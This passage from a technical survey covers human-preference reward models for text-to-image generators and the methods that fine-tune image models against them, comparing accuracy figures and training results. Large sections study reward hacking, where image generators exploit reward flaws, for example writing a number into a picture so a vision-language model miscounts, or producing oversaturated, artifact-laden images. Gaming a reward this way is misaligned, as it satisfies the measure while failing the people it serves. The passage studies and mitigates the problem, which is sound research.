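*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) bases its Human Preference Score (HPS) on choices that people had already made on a Discord server, where a bot offered up to four images and the user sent one back for refinement. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead hired annotators through a data company and trained them. The annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked four to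 nine images per prompt.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app for *Pick-a-Pic*. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie, after which a new image replaces the rejected one. Their reward model, PickScore, was trained on the choices of people who wanted a picture for themselves. For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) returned to paid annotators but used a wider range of images, from nine generators and real photographs. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts, because user prompts are full of style words that can contradict one another. About 15% of the prompts in their source database named the artist Greg Rutkowski.

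The two newest models in the table come from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, and from *HPSv3++* (2026).

| Reward model | Judgements | Who judged | Built on | Held-out accuracy | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 25,205 | 2,659 Discord users | CLIP | 43.5% (chance 26.1%) | 42.0% |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Trained annotators | BLIP | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 583,747 | 4,375 app users | CLIP | 70.5% (chance 56.8%) | 68.0% |
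| HPS v2 | 798,090 | 57 contractors | CLIP | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 9–19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.9% | – |
| HPSv3++ | 212,000 more | Annotators, with automatic checks | Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.7% on HPSv3's test | – |

BLIP, like CLIP, is a network trained to match images with text. Random guessing would score 50% except where the table gives another figure. The first HPS was tested on picking out the chosen image from a set of up to four. PickScore's test gives half a point when the user marks a tie and the model doesn't predict one, or the reverse.

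### How high can accuracy go?

Four of these reward models predicted people's preferences about as well as a person or better. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can outscore a person by learning the majority's taste, without detecting anything a person would miss. Suppose 70% of people prefer picture $A$ to picture $B$. Two random people agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, but a model that always answers $A$ agrees with a random person 70% of the time. A human judge scores lower because their answers also reflect their own taste.

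Agreement between people is therefore a floor for the best possible accuracy, and it also implies a ceiling. If two random people agree with probability $a$, the best possible predictor of one person's choice has an accuracy between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

For a given rate of agreement between annotators, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is greatest when opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair of images. It is lowest when people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided on all the others. ImageReward's annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, which puts the maximum between 65% and 78%. A reward model that scores 66% could therefore be close to the maximum or 12 points below it. This range is approximate because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

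PickScore's human accuracy figure instead measures how often people correctly guessed which image a stranger had picked. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to make these guesses without knowing what the stranger had in mind. Some of the apparent noise in users' choices may also be stable personal taste. The dataset records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to fit separate rewards for the 631 most active users.

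How often annotators agree depends heavily on which images they compare. In the HPS v2 data, they agreed 93% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 62% of the time when the two came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. *DPOK* (2023) found that ImageReward's accuracy also varied with the prompt, from 86% for colour and 74% for counting on simple prompts to 65% on complicated prompts from real users. An accuracy of 83% on one dataset can therefore be a weaker result than 70% on another.

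Ma and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by running the reward models on the same four test sets:

| Scorer | HPSv3 test | HPS v2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| LAION predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
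| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

The LAION predictor beats ImageReward on the HPS v2 test even though it doesn't use the prompts. People rating that dataset must often have chosen the image that was more attractive in general, or the one from the better generator. All the models from 2023 do much worse on the HPSv3 test, which includes images from newer generators and good photographs. On ImageReward's own test, two years of work and several times as much data raised accuracy by less than two points.

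Ranking generators is easier than ranking two images, because errors average out over many images. HPSv3's ranking of 11 generators correlated with the human ranking at 0.94.

### Reward models built on vision-language models

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a VLM and trains it together with a small output network on top. The model outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single reward, so it can represent uncertainty about an image. Adding the spread raised accuracy on the HPSv3 test only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. The base network mattered far more. With the same training data, accuracy was 63.5% for a CLIP-based version, 66.3% for a 2-billion-parameter VLM and 76.9% for the 7-billion-parameter VLM.

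The data had also improved. Annotators had to pass a test that compared their choices with those of professional artists. Except for the choices they collected from Midjourney users, Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95%. This filter removes mistakes, but it also removes close calls, which make up most of the pairs from a generator that is already good.

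Comparisons also go out of date as generators improve. *Linear-DPO* (2026) reports that much of the HPSv3 data comes from old diffusion models, and keeps only 210,008 of the 1.17 million comparisons for work with newer ones. *HPSv3++* adds comparisons between images that a single recent generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning needs this kind of comparison, whereas many older pairs compare an image from a strong generator with one from a weak generator. Annotators judged prompt match and aesthetic quality separately. To preserve what HPSv3 had learned, training removed the part of each update that conflicted with the old data.

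*HPSv3++* reaches 86.7% on the HPSv3 test and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, 9.8 and 5.5 points above HPSv3. On its own new test pairs it scores 88.1% for matching the prompt and 79.1% for aesthetics. Those last two figures are probably too high, because two automatic judges, one of them HPSv3, checked every human label, and the team discarded a label when both disagreed with it. This removed about 97,000 of 309,000 labels. Some were surely errors, but others must have been correct labels that both models got wrong, and the test no longer contains those cases.

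A reward model that predicts human preferences more accurately can also be worse at telling whether a description matches an image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models by pairing one image with a correct and an incorrect description and checking which gets the higher reward. When the descriptions differed in where objects were, ImageReward was right 52.0% of the time and PickScore 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, while a VLM with no preference training, asked whether the image was a good one for the description, scored 97.0%. On ImageReward's comparisons, however, HPSv3 scored 66.8% and the same VLM 56.6%.

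Su and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes visual understanding. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 was built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap between HPSv3 and the tested VLM may come from the difference in versions. The conclusion still seems right, because a smaller VLM that Su and colleagues finetuned themselves also lost much of its understanding, and updating fewer of its weights barely helped.

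They blame the form of the data. Two images for one prompt usually differ in style and polish as well as in correctness, so a network can predict most choices from style and polish alone. This may be why ImageReward was right about 80% of the time on location prompts in *DPOK*, where it compared two images, but near chance when only the words changed. They add pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt, made from existing visual question datasets without new labels. Lee and colleagues' prompt-classification task did much the same in 2023. The reward model trained on the mixed pairs was more accurate at comparing both images and prompts. On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, counts, colours and positions, images chosen with it scored on average 4.0% higher than those chosen with other reward models, and the gain from reinforcement learning was 5.5%. HPSv3 did worse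 despite having six times as many preference pairs.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using an extracted reward instead. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that HPSv3 favours attractive images that ignore the prompt. It therefore has Gemini 3 Flash compare images in pairs, in both orders, and uses each image's share of wins as the reward.

### Low scores for detailed pictures

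In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, described a fault in reward models built on CLIP and BLIP, which often prefer a plain picture that shows just what the prompt mentions to a richer and better-looking one. Their explanation treats CLIP similarity as a ratio of amounts of information:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

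Here $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v)$ is the information in the image, and $I(v;t)$ is the information they share. Suppose a short prompt holds 4 units of information and two images both show all of it. A plain image with 9 units scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.67$, while a detailed one with 16 scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.50$, even though it also shows everything the user asked for. The formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation because CLIP doesn't measure information, but CLIP's training does reward an image only for matching its caption.

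To fix this, Ba and colleagues had a language model rewrite 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts in more detail, and used recent generators to make an image from each. They assumed that these refined images were better than both images in the original pair. They trained two scores. The first, ICT, measures how much of the prompt an image contains. Its training target for the image the user had preferred is $\min(\text{CLIP}/\theta,\,1)$, so a CLIP score above the threshold $\theta$ isn't penalized. The target for the refined image is always 1. The second score, HP, takes only the image as input and is trained to rank refined above preferred above rejected. The reward is the product of the two scores.

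| Scorer | Preferred above rejected | Refined above preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT and HP combined | 66.4% | 100% |

In the first column, where people made the choices, PickScore is clearly ahead of the repaired reward. The order in the second column was an assumption built into the dataset. The repaired reward's perfect score there shows that it can recognise images from the newer generators, which may not be the same as recognising rich detail. The fault does seem real for CLIP and ImageReward. When Ba and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to maximise CLIP similarity, its average score from the LAION predictor fell from 6.29 to 5.18, while training on the HP score raised it to 6.45.

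### Turning a curated set into a reward

Ba and colleagues' refined images served as examples of good pictures that nobody had compared with anything. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, go further and learn a reward from reference images alone. They train a discriminator $D$, a network that has to tell reference images from the generator's own output, by minimising

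$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{reference}}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{generated}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The generator learns by reinforcement learning to get a high score from $D$, and $D$ continues to train on the generator's latest images. For a perfect discriminator,

$$\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

which is the relative reward of Nuti and colleagues, with the reference set in the place of the expert model. A discriminator can therefore learn what curated finetuning could not, that a sixth finger is an error, because such hands appear only among the generated images.

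The two methods also train the generator towards different objectives, even with the same reference images. Ordinary finetuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \Vert p_{\text{gen}})$, which is large when the generator fails to produce some kind of picture in the reference set. Maximising the average log ratio, while keeping the discriminator up to date, minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \Vert p_{\text{ref}})$, which is large when the generator makes pictures unlike any in the reference set. The second objective directly penalises visible defects, but it penalises a loss of variety only weakly.

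Mao and colleagues tried two versions on Stable Diffusion 3. One starts with PickScore as the discriminator and retrains its last two layers whenever generated images begin to score higher than the references. The other adds a small classifier to DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose vision network, and scores both the whole image and random patches of it. Twelve expert evaluators compared the results on 100 prompts per reward. They preferred the PickScore version's image quality to that of a model trained on a fixed PickScore 70.0% of the time, though the two models' PickScores were almost equal (22.78 and 22.82). The DINOv2 version won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model on aesthetics, and over 70% against ordinary finetuning on both aesthetics and quality.

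As few as 200 reference images seemed to be enough, but the evidence is similarity to the references as measured by DINO, the same kind of network that supplied the reward. Qwen-Image generated the references, eight for each prompt. Human judgement therefore entered mainly through the choice of Qwen-Image's pictures as worth imitating, and the discriminator could reward any feature that distinguished them from Stable Diffusion's, whether or not people care about it. When the references were anime or science-fiction pictures, the same method moved the generator towards those styles.

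## Training an image model against a reward

A reward model only scores pictures, so to get better pictures, researchers have to use the scores to update the image model's weights. The main methods differ in what they require of the reward and in how many computing resources they use, and all of them can raise the score while making the pictures worse.

### Policy gradients over denoising steps

DDPO, the reinforcement learning method that Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a numerical score from the reward function. The model generates a picture, the reward function scores it, and training makes the denoising steps that produced high-scoring pictures more likely.

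This works because the sampler adds a little randomness at every step. It draws the next, cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network, so the probability of each step is easy to compute, although the probability of the finished picture is not. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

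A positive reward moves the network's predicted mean towards the step the sampler took, and a negative one moves it away. Black and colleagues first subtract the prompt's average reward and divide by its standard deviation, so that below-average pictures get negative rewards. To get four updates from each batch of 256 pictures, they multiply each step's term in the gradient by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. They clip this ratio to a very narrow range around 1, because the estimate becomes unreliable once the model has changed a lot since generating the pictures.

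The reward can therefore be anything a computer can calculate, even the size of the image file. Rewarding small JPEG files led to smooth subjects with no background. But training needs many samples. A run used about 50,000 pictures and took four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips. The finetuned model, though, generates pictures as fast as the original. For the prompt "wolf", adding the aesthetic predictor's gradient during sampling raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture. DDPO raised it to 6.63, and the finetuned model took four seconds per picture.

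Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with repeatedly finetuning the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on its own output. One version of the finetuning weighted each picture by its reward, and the other trained only on pictures whose reward was above a threshold. With the same number of calls to the reward function, DDPO reached higher rewards for file size and aesthetics. The finetuning methods collected 10,000 pictures per round. Smaller, more frequent rounds improved their results up to a point, but their rewards stayed below DDPO's.

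The RAFT experiment described earlier seems to contradict this, because finetuning on the best of several outputs matched DDPO's aesthetic score in much less time. But Dong and colleagues measured training time rather than calls to the reward. They also worked at a resolution where the base model was poor, which may have made it easy for either method to improve the score.

Since 2025, most work on flow models has used a group-relative version of this idea, known as GRPO. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are the best-known examples. For each prompt, the model generates a group of $G$ pictures, and each picture's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

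$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With $\rho$ as the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, training maximises the average over steps and pictures of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \Vert p_{\text{base}})$$

The clipping removes any incentive to change a step's probability by more than a factor of about $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in one update. Flow models normally add no randomness after the initial noise, so their steps have no probabilities to adjust. These methods therefore use a sampler that adds noise during sampling.

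Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference in reward count as much as a large one. If four pictures have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best has an advantage of 1.73. It has the same advantage if the rewards are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, although a difference of 0.01 may be noise in the reward model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO* that leaving out the division reduced the damage from reward hacking with almost no loss of reward.

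### Backpropagating the reward's gradient

Most learned rewards are neural networks, so they can provide more than a score. Their gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the reward. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, pass this gradient back through the denoising steps to the model's weights. If $x_0$ is the finished picture and $x_k$ the noisy picture $k$ steps before it, their method, AlignProp, estimates the gradient as

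$$\nabla_\theta r \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial x_k}{\partial \theta}$$

Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps requires storing the intermediate results of every network layer at each step, which takes about a terabyte of memory for a single picture. Training only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, halves that. Recomputing most intermediate results when they are needed, instead of storing them, reduces it further to about 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card.

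With the full sum, the model collapsed within two epochs, producing the same picture for every prompt. AlignProp therefore chooses $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Random stopping gave an average reward of 3.30, compared with 2.91 for always stopping after one step. The early, noisy steps mostly determine what a picture shows and the late steps mostly determine its fine detail, so training only the last steps has little effect on content.

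Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after 100 epochs of training, using prompts the models had not trained on:

| Method | Aesthetic score | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| Reward-weighted finetuning | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

AlignProp reached an HPS v2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware. Both models were trained on this score as their reward, but people also preferred AlignProp's pictures to DDPO's, choosing them 82.4% of the time for quality and 63.6% for matching the text.

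The method needs a reward with a usable gradient, so it can't use file size or a score that a vision-language model writes as text. It also raises the same worry that Ho and Salimans had about classifier guidance, that following a network's gradient resembles trying to fool the network.

### Preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the KL-penalised optimum, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

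$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \text{constant}$$

Every finetuned model implies a reward for each picture, which is how much more often it produces that picture than the base model does, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two pictures' rewards to give the probability that people prefer one to the other. The constant cancels because both pictures come from the same prompt. Training then adjusts the image model until its implied reward predicts the recorded choices.

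A diffusion model can't easily compute $\log p(x)$, so Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, use denoising errors instead. They add noise to a picture and let $d(x)$ be the base model's squared error minus the current model's. For a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$, the loss of Diffusion-DPO is essentially

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\kappa\,[\,d(x_w) - d(x_l)\,]\big)}$$

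where the constant $\kappa$ includes $\beta$. The loss falls when the model improves at denoising winners relative to losers. It also falls if the model gets worse at both, provided it gets worse faster at the losers, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good pictures.

Training directly on preference pairs requires keeping a frozen copy of the base model beside the one being trained, but no scores, reward gradients or new images. Because the pairs are fixed, they don't penalise new kinds of mistakes that the model develops during training.

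Wallace and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO to train models on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons. In one test, people preferred the resulting SDXL model to the original 70% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also finetuned the same base models on only the winning pictures, using the ordinary denoising loss. The finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its base model in 55.5% of comparisons, but any amount of this finetuning made SDXL worse.

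They attribute this to the quality of the data relative to the model. Many of the Pick-a-Pic pictures came from Dreamlike and an early version of SDXL, which were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worse than the finished SDXL. Suppose the winning pictures have an average quality of 6 and the losing ones 5. Imitating the winners pulls a model towards 6, which improves a model at 4 but worsens a model at 7. A model at 7 can still use the comparison, because whatever makes a 6 better than a 5 may also make an 8 better than a 7.

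Startsev and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their carefully selected pictures improved the aesthetics of all five versions of Stable Diffusion, so plain finetuning doesn't always harm a good model. To improve a model, finetuning needs pictures better than those the model generates, and such pictures become harder to find as models improve.

### SRPO: a reward relative to itself

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, return to backpropagation but avoid the long chain of steps. They generate a clean picture and add noise $\epsilon$ that they have recorded. The model removes only a small part of the noise, $\Delta\sigma$, and the recorded noise accounts for the rest:

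$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

The resulting image is clear enough to score even when $x_t$ is almost pure noise, and the gradient passes through the network only once, so training can include the early steps with little compute. Training on those steps may also reduce reward hacking. Annotators marked images as oversaturated, too smooth or lacking detail much more often when Shen and colleagues trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels than when they trained only on the first quarter.

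Their full method, SRPO, also changes the reward. It scores each picture twice with the same reward model, once with a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference:

$$r_{\text{rel}}(x) = r(x, c_{+}) - r(x, c_{-})$$

According to Shen and colleagues, HPS v2 favours reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. A reddish tint that raises both scores equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The goal-baseline correction for CLIP rewards works in much the same way.

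The SRPO paper compared five ways of finetuning FLUX.1-dev, a large open flow model, with HPS v2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators rated pictures generated from 500 prompts, and the table gives the percentage they rated excellent. ReFL and DRaFT-LV backpropagate only through the last part of denoising, and Direct-Align is the SRPO training procedure with an ordinary reward.

| Method | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall | GPU-hours |
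|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

The four methods that maximised the ordinary reward all raised it, but all produced fewer excellent pictures than the original model. SRPO barely changed either automatic score, yet people rated its pictures much higher. Direct-Align did no better than the competing methods, so most of SRPO's gain evidently came from the relative reward. That reward targeted realism and detail, which the annotators were also rating, whereas the other methods had no such target. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much the choice of reward matters. SRPO also depends on using words that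 the reward model has learned. It worked well for "painting", which is frequent in the HPS training data, but produced grid-like artifacts for "cyberpunk", which is rarer there.

### How the reward can rise while quality falls

Suppose a prompt can lead to three kinds of picture. The base model draws a plain picture 69% of the time, a striking one 30% of the time, and a garish one with an extra arm 1% of the time. People would rate these 0, 1 and −2. The reward model likes strong colours and doesn't detect the arm, so it gives 0, 1 and 2. The KL-penalised optimum then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

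| $\beta$ | Striking pictures | Garish pictures | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 52% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 64% | 1.62 | −0.92 |

The reward rises in every row, but true quality rises a little and then collapses. The reward model correctly scores about 99% of the images the base model generates, so a test on ordinary samples would hardly reveal the flaw. The penalty prevents the collapse if $\beta$ is high enough, but it also limits the gain. No value of $\beta$ gives an average quality above about 0.43, although the base model can already generate images with a quality of 1.

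Black and colleagues saw extreme cases of over-optimization in 2023. Rewarding large image files eventually turned pictures into noise, which is hard to compress. When the reward came from LLaVA's description of how many animals a picture showed, the model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture of eight turtles had "sixx ttutttas" written above it, and LLaVA's output counted six. DDPO had no KL penalty, and Black and colleagues picked the last saved version before the pictures deteriorated, which works only if someone is inspecting them.

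### Aesthetic rewards, consistency rewards and artifacts

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) tested how different kinds of reward fail. The team trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens rather than by diffusion, so the results concern the rewards more than the denoising process. One run used HPS, which predicts human preference. Two others rewarded consistency with the prompt. One of these used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are in the picture, and the other used ORM, a vision-language model finetuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked each run with eight measures and by looking at the pictures.

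Training on each reward mostly improved scores on measures of the same kind. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and made the objects and their arrangement less accurate. Scores in that run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on either consistency reward produced simple scenes with an object in the middle and lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference.

Every run also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing a prompt and containing one picture with an artifact and one without. With ties counted as half, HPS scored the artifact-free picture higher 53% of the time, close to chance. The figure was 68% for ImageReward but only 42% for the LAION aesthetic predictor, which tended to score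 the picture with the artifact higher. The detector and ORM each gave both pictures the same score in more than two-thirds of the pairs.

This explains why combining rewards helped only partly. HPS and the detector limited each other where one measured something the other did not, and the combined run was more stable. But if neither reward responds to a duplicated limb, a weighted sum of the two won't respond to it either. The images also remained oversaturated because training continued to favour gains in HPS.

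Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for reward hacking in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. The highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts, but the usual loss, a constant minus the weighted sum of rewards, sets the same target for all of them. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't cause hacking. The more convincing part of their argument is that training keeps maximising the reward even after a prompt's pictures have reached the highest score a good picture can get, and the score can then rise only by exploiting flaws in the reward.

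Their remedy gives each prompt its own target. They generate a set of candidates, keep those that no other candidate beats on the rewards taken together, and train the model towards the scores of the ones they kept. People preferred the results to those of other methods nearly 80% of the time, but only 17.1% of pictures scored higher than the base model's on all four rewards. The conflict between rewards is easy to reproduce. When Ba and colleagues trained a model on CLIP similarity alone, CLIP similarity rose 7.3% in 400 steps while HPS fell 2.8%.

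### A small reward for a specific fault

Hong and colleagues instead add a reward for the missing quality. ArtifactReward asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and takes the probability of "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Human judgement enters through about 200 pictures labelled as sound or flawed. The method uses these labels to improve the question put to the model, without changing the model's weights. A program finds pictures that the model misjudges with the current wording, has a language model analyse the errors and propose new wordings, and keeps the ones that best fit the labels. The first version asked only whether there were artifacts that looked unrealistic. One improved version lists things to check, such as lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction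 to ignore deliberate surrealism.

ArtifactReward preferred the sound picture in 80% of the pairs. If the pictures that shaped the question also appeared in this test, the figure is too high. The more useful test is training. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, these are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro:

| Reward used for training | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
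|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone raised the pictures' aesthetic scores but lowered their realism scores compared with the original model's. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above the original model's level but lowered aesthetic scores, probably because GPT-4o also gives higher scores to strong colours. With the 1-billion-parameter model, HPS training raised all three scores even without ArtifactReward, so the clearest benchmark evidence of reward hacking comes from the larger model. No people rated the trained models' pictures in these benchmarks.

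### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

A KL penalty applies to every picture, including those the reward model scores correctly. If the garish picture in the example could be flagged and excluded, the model could be trained on the rest with $\beta = 0.25$, and 96% of its output would be striking. He et al. base GARDO on this idea.

GARDO flags a picture when its reward is much higher than other reward models would suggest. Let $w(r(x))$ be the share of the batch that picture $x$ beats according to reward $r$. The suspicion score is

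$$U(x) = w(r(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(\hat r_k(x))$$

where the other rewards $\hat r_k$ are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Only the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest scores incur the KL penalty. The other reward models don't otherwise drive the training.

GARDO makes two further changes to address the penalty's drawbacks. It periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with the current model, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. This weakens the penalty's protection considerably. With an ordinary penalty, $n$ replacements would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n+1$, if training reached the optimum before each replacement and again after the last. GARDO also multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in the group, measured with DINOv3 embeddings. It doesn't adjust below-average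 pictures, since otherwise training could reward pictures just for being strange.

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, one for rendering text correctly and another, GenEval, for drawing what the prompt specifies. They used HPSv3 as one measure of quality, and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
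|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

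Without a penalty, the trained reward rose sharply while quality and diversity fell. The KL penalty kept quality and diversity near or above their original levels, but the trained reward was much lower after the same number of steps. GARDO kept nearly all of the reward gained without a penalty. On text it did this without reducing quality, but on GenEval the HPSv3 score was still below the original model's, so some reward hacking probably remained. HPSv3 is also a reward model rather than a panel of people, but GARDO didn't use it to choose which pictures to penalise.

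A counting test shows more directly that the penalty can limit what a model learns. He et al. trained models on prompts asking for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts asking for ten, which the base model got right 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ and 28% with no penalty, while GARDO reached 38%.

### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture fools a classifier. If a barely visible change can lower a picture's reward sharply, the high score probably depends on something people don't care about. They therefore replace the reward with its lowest value near the picture:

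$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x r(x) \rVert}\right)$$

The flattened reward is a picture's score after the small change that lowers it most. If one picture's score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 under such a change and another's drops from 0.8 to 0.75, the flattened reward favours the second picture, even though the ordinary reward favours the first. RSA-FT also makes a similar worst-case change to the image model's weights before computing each update. It needs the reward's gradient, so it works with AlignProp and similar methods, but it doesn't require retraining the reward model or adding more reward models.

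As a first test, they finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 and measured sharpness, the average drop from $r$ to $\tilde r$. The sharper the reward became during training, the lower PickScore and ImageReward fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Sharpness and hacking both tend to grow during training, so these correlations don't prove that one causes the other.

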